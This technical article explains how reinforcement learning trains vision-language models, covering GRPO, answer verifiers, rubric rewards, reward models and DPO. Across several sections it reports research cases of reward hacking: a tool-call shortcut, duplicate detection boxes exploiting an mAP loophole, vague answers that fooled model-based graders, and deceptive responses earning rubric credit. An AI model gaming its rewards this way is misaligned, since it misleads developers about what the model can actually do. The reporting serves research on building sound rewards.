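# Reinforcement learning for multi-modal models and its safety questions

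## How reinforcement learning updates a multi-modal model

A multi-modal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text and images, video or sound. Reinforcement learning trains such a model on its own attempts. The model produces several outputs, a scoring procedure gives each a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from very large collections of text and images. They use it to improve how models reason about pictures, follow people's preferences, generate images and operate computers or robots.

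Most of the public research concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Controlled experiments mostly use open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so their findings may not apply to much larger commercial systems.

### From pixels to an answer

A typical vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this layout for a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The encoder turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers). The projector, a small network that Alibaba calls a merger, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

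According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the previous generation's encoder cuts the image into patches at steps of 14 pixels and computes features for each patch. The projector combines each two-by-two block of patches into a single "visual token", a vector of the same length as a word's vector. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels therefore becomes 1,024 visual tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that these tokens enter the language model's input alongside the words of the question. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

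The image can affect the answer only through these vectors. The language model learned to write fluently from text alone before it was given images, so it can still produce a plausible answer while giving the visual tokens little weight.

Developers can freeze some of the three parts during training, leaving their parameters unchanged while the rest of the model learns. Alibaba's developers first trained only Qwen3-VL's projector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts. In an extreme case, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trained only a 50-million-parameter projector, which connected a 400-million-parameter encoder to a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model.

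Practice also differs during reinforcement learning. *Vision-G1* (2025) trains a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by freezing the encoder and tuning only the language model. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) makes the same choice because updating the encoder made training unstable and images worse. Its system generates images as well as reading them, so this result may not apply to a model that only reads them.

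In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) updated every part of the model, then detached the encoder and tested it alone. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the encoder scored 1.83 percentage points higher on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, after preference training than after imitation training. Their preference method learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the result does not show how training on freshly sampled answers affects an encoder. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the results of experiments on freezing parts of the model as mixed. With a frozen encoder, reinforcement learning can change how the language model uses the visual tokens, but it cannot restore details the encoder did not pass on.

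### Imitation and reward on the same question

Take a bar chart and the question "In which year were sales highest?", where the correct answer is 2019. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies a finished response, perhaps two sentences comparing the bars and then the year. Training raises the probability of each token of that response, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The quantity it minimises is

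$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I,q,y_{<t})$$

where $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y_t$ the $t$-th token of the supplied response, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The choice of phrase counts as much as the year, and the model never meets one of its own mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses itself. It is called the policy because it assigns probabilities to possible responses. Some of its responses end in 2019 and some do not. A checking program compares each with the correct year, and training makes the tokens of the better responses more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, describes both SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula, which multiplies each token's update by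 a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, but in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative.

The difference can matter when the task changes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which the model sees four cards and must combine their values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.2% to 14.2%, while SFT lowered it to 5.6%. On a street-navigation task with unfamiliar direction words, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 35.7% to 45.0%, and SFT lowered it to 2.5%. The gain in the card game was small, and on both tasks SFT lowered performance by more than reinforcement learning raised it. Chu and colleagues still ran a round of SFT before reinforcement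 learning, because without it the model's output format was too erratic to train on.

### GRPO, step by step

The best-known update rule in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt. For each image and question, training goes through these steps:

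1. Sample a group of responses from the current policy.
2. Give each response a reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than its group.
5. Raise the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative one, with a clip that removes the incentive for large changes.
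6. Optionally, subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.

With the image written in, the objective that training maximises is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\lvert o_i\rvert}\sum_{t=1}^{\lvert o_i\rvert}\Big\{\min\big[r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

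$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,I,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,I,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}$ | average over training prompts and sampled groups |
| $I$, $q$ | the image and the question |
| $G$ | number of responses in the group |
| $o_i$, $\lvert o_i\rvert$ | the $i$-th response and its length in tokens |
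| $o_{i,t}$, $o_{i,<t}$ | the $t$-th token of that response and the tokens before it |
| $\pi_\theta$ | the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$ |
| $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | the copy of the policy that produced the group |
| $r_{i,t}$ | how far the token's probability has moved since sampling |
| $R_i$, $A_i$ | the reward and the advantage of the $i$-th response |
| $\varepsilon$ | the width of the clip |
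| $\beta$ | the weight of the KL penalty |
| $D_{i,t}$ | the KL penalty at that token |

*DeepSeekMath* computes the penalty as $D=x-\log x-1$, where $x$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose the reward for the chart question gives half a point for the correct year and half for following the required format. Five responses might come out like this:

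| Year given | Format followed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | yes | 1 | 1.07 |
| 2019 | yes | 1 | 1.07 |
| 2019 | no | 0.5 | -0.27 |
| 2017 | yes | 0.5 | -0.27 |
| 2021 | no | 0 | -1.60 |

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. The third response gives the right year, but training makes it less likely, by exactly as much as the tidy wrong answer below it. Every token in a response also receives the same advantage, so a faulty step in a response that reaches a good answer is reinforced as much as a sound one.

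The clip applies to each token separately. If a token had probability 0.10 when the model produced it and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the objective rewards raising that probability to at most 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or lowering it to no less than 0.08 when the advantage is negative. The clip has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the policy and its old copy are still identical and every ratio is 1. It can take effect on later updates when developers make several from one batch.

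Settings vary widely. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 responses per question and a KL weight of 0.04. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trained Qwen3-VL-8B to suggest follow-up edits to images, used 8 responses, a clip of 0.2 and a KL weight of 0.15. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty and sets the clip's upper and lower limits separately. Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL itself with a related method, SAPO.

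### The image has no term of its own

The image $I$ enters the formula only through the token probabilities, and no term measures whether it affected the response. If the first response in the table compared the bars and the second guessed 2019 because the caption mentioned that year, both would still receive 1.07, and training would strengthen both habits equally.

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) blame this gap for a model's errors in reading images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and sorted 200 of its mistakes by hand. In 67% of them, the model had misread the picture, for instance by attaching a label to the wrong side of a figure. A weak encoder would produce the same kind of error, so the count alone doesn't show that the objective is at fault.

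GRPO indirectly rewards a model for using the image when that is the only way to get the answer right. The strength of this incentive depends on the questions. When Alibaba's developers assembled worked mathematics examples for the SFT stage of Qwen3-VL, they removed every problem that a text model could solve without the image.

### Groups that teach nothing about correctness

If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, their correctness scores equal the mean and the subtraction leaves zero. Let $p$ be the chance that a single response is correct, and treat the samples as independent. The chance of a group that contains both right and wrong answers is

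$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

With five responses, this is 0.94 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.41 when it succeeds one time in ten. Using sixteen responses would raise the second figure to 0.81 but require more than three times as much sampling.

A format reward can reinforce wrong answers. If all five responses are wrong but three follow the format, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and those three each receive an advantage of 0.82. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a small difference in formatting into a strong training signal, even though the group's rewards contain no information about the chart.

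Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated how common uniform groups are. They used 215,608 mathematics problems that the text model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% would produce no update. About 11% of the problems would produce none at any group size, because the model had solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. The percentages would differ for an image dataset, but the calculation would be the same.

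Developers therefore filter their training data. *DAPO* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's developers sampled 16 responses to each image question and dropped any question with no correct response. They later removed questions the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

This selection may account for some of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-VL to each training question and sorted the questions by whether all, some or none of the answers were right. SFT on only the questions with no right answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 7 points but cut its accuracy on artistic renditions of similar objects by 14.

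When trained on fuller sets, the same model averaged 57.6% accuracy on unfamiliar data after ordinary SFT, 59.5% after GRPO, and 62.1% after SFT without the always-failed questions. GRPO still scored higher on one of the four unfamiliar test sets. The main tasks were naming and locating objects, where the answer is a label or a box, and no model was larger than 7 billion parameters. For these tasks and model sizes, the choice of training questions mattered more for generalisation than the choice between SFT and GRPO.

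### Where the reward comes from

GRPO accepts any number as a reward, so the reward can come from a verifier, a reward model or a judge. A verifier is a program or model that checks a response, usually against a reference answer. Training on its scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses to predict which one they would prefer, and training against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge is a general model prompted to grade responses, without special training in grading. Developers mix these sources, as in Qwen3-VL's training, which used rules where an answer could be checked exactly and judge models for open-ended replies.

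Researchers applied preference training to vision-language models before they tried rule-based rewards. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes how LLaVA-RLHF adapted the preference training used for text chatbots in 2023, adding captions and known answers to the reward model's input so that fluent but false descriptions would score lower. For RLHF-V, people marked and corrected the false passages themselves. Many groups then turned to direct preference optimization (DPO), also from 2023, which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Research changed direction in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a text model that developed long chains of reasoning when trained with GRPO and simple rule-based rewards. Within months, researchers had applied the method to object recognition, segmentation and video, according to *Reinforced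 MLLM* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). By the end of that year, *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had surveyed more than 200 works on images, video and action.

The update rule does not check the reward, so the safety of the result depends first on getting the reward right. When Alibaba's developers trained models to inspect images with tools, early versions learned to make a single tool call on every task, because that was enough to earn the rewards for accuracy and reasoning. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task better. Even when the score is correct, the model may not have used the image, which matters when someone relies on its description of a medical scan or a road.

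Many models have already been trained to refuse dangerous requests before reinforcement learning begins. A batch of chart and geometry questions contains no such requests, so the reward does nothing to preserve that behaviour. The KL penalty is the only term that keeps the policy close to the model it started from, but training computes it on the same questions, and some developers leave it out.

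## Rewards that check the answer

A verifier reduces a whole response to one number. For the question about the bar chart, it must find the year in several paragraphs of reasoning, compare it with 2019 and return a score. A mistake in any of these steps enters the training signal.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a reward system that covers mathematics, charts, documents, video and screen control. The team used it with GRPO to train two open vision-language models, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which has 9 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5V, which has 106 billion, of which 12 billion are active at a time.

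### From a response to a score

For a question with a checkable answer, the system works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer section, where it puts the final result between two special tokens, one that opens the answer and one that closes it.
2. A program copies the text between those tokens and ignores the rest.
3. The program sends this text to the verifier for the question's domain, such as charts or text recognition.
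4. The verifier compares the text with the reference answer and returns 0, 1 or, in some domains, a fraction.

If the model writes three paragraphs about the bars and then marks "2019", only those four characters reach the verifier.

A language model could also read the response and extract the final result. This would let the policy write naturally, and the team found the method accurate for simple questions whose answer is a single number. It often failed once the training data included many kinds of question. Some answer sections were also repetitive or very long, which caused extraction errors, and every wrong extraction led to a wrong reward.

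Many developers mark the answer with the LaTeX command `\boxed{}` instead. *ARS-VLM* (2026), for example, takes the last complete box in a response and gives a reward of 0 if there is none. The GLM team found this command hard to parse when the answer was itself a piece of code, such as a function call for a screen action. The special tokens avoid that problem because they have no other use.

A correct answer outside the markers scores 0, so the team recommends teaching the format thoroughly during SFT. If format errors are still common when reinforcement learning starts, mixing format and correctness rewards can make training unstable. A response that reaches the length limit before answering would also score 0, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. To prevent this, the training program inserts the token that ends the reasoning section, which makes the model give an answer that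 the verifier can score.

### Different rules for different tasks

The table applies the main rules to small examples. The tolerance of 2% and the overlap threshold of 0.5 are illustrative.

| Task | Rule | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a value from a chart | Full reward within a relative tolerance | True value 52, answer 51.5 | 1 |
| Reading a value from a chart | Same rule | True value 52, answer 50 | 0 |
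| Reading text in an image | 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text | "INVOICE 4071" read as "INVOICE 4011" | 0.92 |
| Locating objects | Share of boxes whose overlap passes a threshold | Three boxes with overlaps of 0.82, 0.67 and 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Acting on a screen | Check the kind of action and the overlap with the target | A click, as required, on a box that partly covers the button | Action correct, overlap 0.60 |

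The edit distance is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The overlap measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 10 pixels, it would be 0.82.

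The right way to compare answers depends on the domain. Suppose the correct answer is "43" and the model writes "43.0". In mathematics these are the same number, so the reward is 1. In text recognition the model has to copy what the image shows, and "43.0" has two extra characters. The edit distance is 2 and the longer text has four characters, so the reward is 0.5. The chart verifier allows a numeric tolerance, but not for years, because 2018 and 2019 differ by only 0.05%.

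These rules can still reward the wrong thing. The misread invoice number in the table earns 0.92, although it may be useless to the person who asked for it. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same credit to boxes with overlaps of 0.67 and 0.82, so the model earns no extra reward for placing its box more precisely. *One RL to See Them All* (2025), which trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on eight kinds of visual task, describes the opposite problem. With a strict threshold, almost no early attempts earn a reward. The paper's solution, Dynamic IoU, raises the required overlap in three stages during training.

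*Vero* (2026) measured the benefit of matching the reward to the task. A model trained with a suitable reward for each task averaged 57.2 across the test categories, compared with 51.8 when a single checker built for mathematics scored every task.

### When a model does the checking

Rules reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of text-only models, gives this as a reason to have a language model grade some responses against a reference answer. The GLM system uses both methods. For general questions about images, it tries an exact match first and uses a model only if that fails. A model also grades physics answers with units and answers about long documents.

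The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, to verify answers to general visual questions. The developers found this more robust to errors in the reference answers than string matching, and training became more stable.

Model-based checking can also reward responses that don't answer the question. In pilot experiments lasting more than 500 training iterations, the GLM team saw a model respond to a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it gave "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the language models used as verifiers accepted these answers. A numeric comparison would have rejected both, because neither gives a specific number to compare with the reference.

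If a verifier rejects a correct answer, the model loses a useful example and may learn to avoid a harmless phrasing. If the verifier accepts an evasive answer that works for many questions, the model can earn full reward without solving any of them.

Multiple-choice questions produce some false rewards, because a random guess among four options earns full reward a quarter of the time. The GLM team therefore rewrote those with a unique answer so that the model must supply the answer itself.

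### A detection reward that ignored false boxes

Exact rules can have loopholes too, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *VLM-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to detect objects. Each prompt named several categories, some absent from the picture, and the model had to draw a labelled box around every object it found. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score that depends on how many objects the model finds and how many of its boxes are right.

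The researchers computed mAP with the official code for COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. That code leaves out of the score any category with no true object in the picture. If a prompt asks for dogs, bicycles and umbrellas and the picture has no umbrella, boxes labelled "umbrella" don't lower the score. The model learned to draw boxes, many of them duplicates, for every category in the prompt, and its responses became much longer.

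Shen and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the score by a penalty for extra boxes:

$$R=\min\left(1,\frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right)\times \text{mAP}$$

Here $L_{\text{true}}$ is the number of real objects and $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the number of predicted boxes. With three objects and twelve boxes, an mAP of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.2.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | mAP on a filtered COCO set | Score on OVDEval |
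|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.2 | 25.46 |
| Trained on mAP alone | 11.8 | 21.68 |
| Trained on mAP with the penalty | 21.1 | 31.01 |

OVDEval is a detection benchmark with more varied descriptions. On both tests, the model performed worse after training on the flawed reward than before training. With the penalty, the model also began to reason about which objects were present before drawing boxes. The penalised reward improved the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions as well, but Shen and colleagues compared it with the flawed reward only on the smallest model.

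The researchers suggest that the penalty also makes models more cautious about drawing boxes. After training with it, the 32-billion-parameter model's precision (the share of its boxes that were right) rose by 16.8 points, while its recall (the share of objects it found) rose by only 1.1 points. The penalty still leaves part of the loophole open, because it depends only on the number of boxes. If a picture has three objects and the model finds two of them, it can add one box for an absent category without losing any reward.

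### Weak verifiers in a mixed run

When one model trains on many domains together, a fault in one domain's reward may affect the other domains. The GLM team reports a run that used a carefully tuned verifier for science and mathematics but cruder ones for single-image and multi-image questions. On the single-image questions, the model adjusted its outputs in ways that raised its reward but not its accuracy. On the multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly passed the verifier.

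After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and the overall benchmark average fell. Scores dropped sharply on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, three tests of science, mathematics and diagrams, even though the verifier for those subjects was the well-tuned one. The team concludes that a weakness in the reward for one ability can derail training for all of them.

In this run, rewards rose in some domains while measured ability fell in others, but the cause is less certain. Two verifiers were poor at the same time, and the team describes no matched run with the same data and better verifiers. The report lists other sources of instability, including poor SFT examples and a bonus for varied output. A matched run could also have tested whether a KL penalty, which the team dropped because it held back learning, limits the damage.

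The team's explanation is plausible, because useful learning also spreads between domains. In a separate experiment on the 9-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on screen tasks alone improved results in every domain tested, including science and chart reading. All these tasks share the same parameters, so a bad habit could spread the same way.

Developers can look for such faults by tracking each data source separately. *One RL to See Them All* labels every training example with its source and reports rewards, response lengths and overlap scores by source, because an overall average can stay steady while one source fails. Through detailed monitoring, the developers found exploding gradients (runaway updates) in the vision encoder and then froze the encoder. In the GLM run, however, rewards were rising in the exploited domains, so only a comparison with accuracy on a separate test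 would have revealed the problem.

### Choosing questions of the right difficulty

Even with a perfect verifier, a group of responses provides no learning signal about correctness when every response is right. In a GLM pilot experiment, the model exceeded 90% accuracy on over half of the prompts after 200 training steps. Eight independent responses are all correct 43% of the time at 90% accuracy, and 85% of the time at 98% accuracy. Generating responses takes most of the training time, so much of the computation would produce no update.

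The team's remedy is Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Sampling. Before training, several existing models attempt every question, and the team combines their success rates with human judgements to sort the questions into difficulty levels. During training, the program records how often the current policy succeeds at each level, then draws fewer questions that are too easy or too hard and more of medium difficulty. The team reports that this speeds up learning and improves final performance.

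The program also generates extra groups to replace those it expects to be useless. If $u$ is the share of groups in the last step that were all right or all wrong, it multiplies the number of groups by

$$\frac{1}{1-u}$$

and smooths this factor over successive steps. If 60% of groups were uniform, the factor is 2.5. The program then keeps the groups with the most even split between right and wrong responses. Unlike *DAPO*, the GLM method fixes the number of responses in advance, which makes it easier to divide the work among many processors.

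### Rewards for partly checkable tasks

Many visual questions have a checkable answer but also depend on details and steps that checking the answer doesn't cover. The GLM team acknowledges that its models sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. One remedy is to grade responses with a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular question. For the bar chart, the rubric might require the response to name 2019, read the tallest bar as 52 and explain the comparison clearly.

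In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Huawei (2026) use a separate procedure for each type of criterion. A language model extracts the year or the bar's height from the response, and a fixed program compares it with the correct value. The programs cover text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes and points. No program can check whether an explanation is clear, so the language model scores clarity as 0, 0.5 or 1.

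The researchers don't give this model the correct value when it extracts one from the response, because it might copy it. They never give it the image, because it might solve the problem itself and credit the response with an answer the response doesn't contain.

The scores then go through two adjustments:

- The training program spreads out scores that are close together. Text-recognition scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so that differences between good transcriptions have more effect on the update. If every response in a group falls below the pass threshold, the adjustment can't raise any of them above 0.5.
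- The program adds up the weighted scores, but essential criteria come first. The whole reward is 0 if a response fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two. A response that names the wrong year therefore earns nothing for reading the tallest bar correctly.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on three open datasets and tested it on 15 benchmarks. It averaged 73.5 before this training.

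| Training data | Answer checking alone | Robust rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains from rubrics are small and uneven. With the DeepVision data, the MathVerse score rose from 73.9 to 79.6, but the DynaMath score fell from 80.0 to 76.4. For both methods, the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its average on the same 15 benchmarks, which makes differences of one or two points less certain. *V-Rubrics* (2026) found a gain of similar size on Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding rubric scores to the answer check raised the average on general and knowledge tests by 1.79 points, though answer checking alone remained slightly better on one of these tests.

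The evidence about cheating is more direct. Yu and colleagues measured how often their scoring model gave undeserved credit on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately defective ones. The defective responses included some with no final answer and some written to deceive the scorer.

| Scoring setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, deceptive response |
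|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Scorer also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Scorer also sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| Judge replaces the checking programs | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changes between setups, so a developer who measured only that would miss the difference. In one example, the task is to identify the component in a power plant diagram that uses coal and water to make steam. The correct answer is the boiler, but the defective response describes a "main heat exchange vessel" at length without ever naming it. The judge gave this response full credit. In the full method, the scoring model found no answer to extract, and the checking program returned 0.

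Even the full method gave undeserved credit on 18% of the criteria in the deceptive set, and a policy in training can make thousands of attempts to find such weaknesses. The audit used a fixed set of responses, so it does not measure how often a policy would find these weaknesses. The method also depends on the models that write the rubrics. If a rubric omits an important step, a response can skip it and still earn full reward.

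### How newer systems combine these checks

The GLM developers trained their later model, described in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), on more than 30 categories of task together. Its reward system runs separately from the main training program. Rule-based verifiers run on the same machines as the training and return scores immediately, while model judges answer requests over a network. The system combines the scores using settings for each task. It can score each response as soon as the model finishes it, so a few slow responses don't delay the rest. Every example has a source label, and the developers track reward and success rates for each source.

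Reinforcement learning after SFT raised GLM-5V-Turbo's score by 7.7% on CharXiv, a test of chart understanding, and by 4.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but by only 0.2% on a test of back-end programming. Long computer tasks remained hard to verify because their goals are often vague and many sequences of actions can succeed, so the developers also trained the model on smaller tasks with clearer answers, such as finding a button or predicting the next action.

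Some abilities that were not trained declined, especially those least related to the training tasks. The developers suspect that training concentrates the model's capacity and reasoning patterns on the tasks it is trained on. When an ability is hard to turn into a training task, they suggest training the model on a related task that is easier to set up. In their experience, training the model to turn an interface design into code in a single step also improved its performance on longer programming tasks.

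## Rewards learned from preferences

Many requests have no reference answer. Two people describing the same photograph will choose different words and details, and both descriptions may be good. But people can usually say which of two descriptions they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict those choices.

### From comparisons to a score

Each training example contains an image, a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred response. Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a parked bicycle. Response A mentions the dog and the bicycle. Response B adds a cyclist who isn't there, so an annotator prefers A.

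The reward model reads the image, the prompt and one response, and outputs a number. Developers usually start from a model that has completed SFT and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a score. To learn from the label, they need a rule that connects two scores to a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out for text models. With the image written in, it becomes

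$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(I,q,y_w)-r(I,q,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training minimises the pairwise loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted probability that people prefer A | Loss if they do |
|---|---|---|
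| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| -1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

If A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that A is preferred is about 0.73. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. The adjustment is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, so it is almost three times as strong when the model wrongly scores B higher by 1 as when it correctly scores A higher by 1.

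Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing in the table. A score of 2.4 therefore has no fixed meaning and could be high for one photograph and low for another. GRPO can still use such scores, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant that all responses to the same prompt share.

### Extra facts for the reward model

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000 to train LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. Crowdworkers chose the response with fewer hallucinations (statements that the image does not support) and considered helpfulness only if the responses tied. Sun and colleagues trained one reward model for both criteria, although developers of text models had begun to collect separate preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

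In early runs, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations. It had started from the same SFT model as the policy, so it was also weak at relating text to images. The researchers gave it captions to compensate. If none of the five captions for the photograph mentions a cyclist, they provide evidence against response B even when the reward model misinterprets the picture. The researchers also penalised long responses and wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

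The table gives results for a policy with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-Bench compares the general quality of the model's answers with that of GPT-4's answers. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations and gives scores from 0 to 6. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of visual ability.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
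| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model, with facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

With the larger reward model, ordinary RLHF raised general quality by seven points but did not improve the hallucination score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The last row has better results on all three tests, but it adds both captions and penalties, so the table doesn't show how much the captions contributed. A short or evasive answer can also score well on MMHal-Bench.

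### Corrections in place of rankings

It can be unclear which of two long descriptions is better when each has a different error, such as a miscount in one and an invented person in the other. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct the false passages instead. An annotator would delete the cyclist from response B and leave the rest unchanged. The original and corrected versions then form a training pair that differs only in the facts, so length and style provide little information about which version is preferred.

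The researchers collected corrections for 1,400 prompts. Responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. In training, each corrected passage counted five times as much as unchanged text.

They applied the method to Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. On Object HalBench, which checks detailed descriptions for objects that are not in the picture, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. On 146 broader examples that people checked by hand, the results were more modest:

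| Model | Any hallucination | Hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| Muffin after SFT on human-labelled visual questions | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| RLHF-V | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% is the relative fall in the last column, from 33.6% to 21.9%. More than half of the responses still contained some error. Ordinary SFT on visual questions accounts for half of the fall in all errors, but it did not reduce object errors, so the fall in object errors probably came from the corrections.

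Later projects needed more data than people could easily correct. *RLAIF-V* (2024) replaced human labels with feedback from open models. It reports that substituting a weaker open model for a commercial one gave poor labels, so the project also changed how the feedback was generated. MM-RLHF returned to human judgement on a larger scale, with 120,000 preference pairs, according to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models*.

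### Training on pairs without a reward model

RLHF-V uses a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the usual goal of RLHF, to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The best policy for that goal multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

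$$r(I,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,q)}+\beta\log Z(I,q)$$

The term $Z$ comes from the rescaling and would be very costly to compute. It is the same for every response to a prompt, however, so it disappears when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Write $h$ for the first term on the right, which is called the implicit reward. The DPO loss is then

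$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(h(I,q,y_w)-h(I,q,y_l)\big)$$

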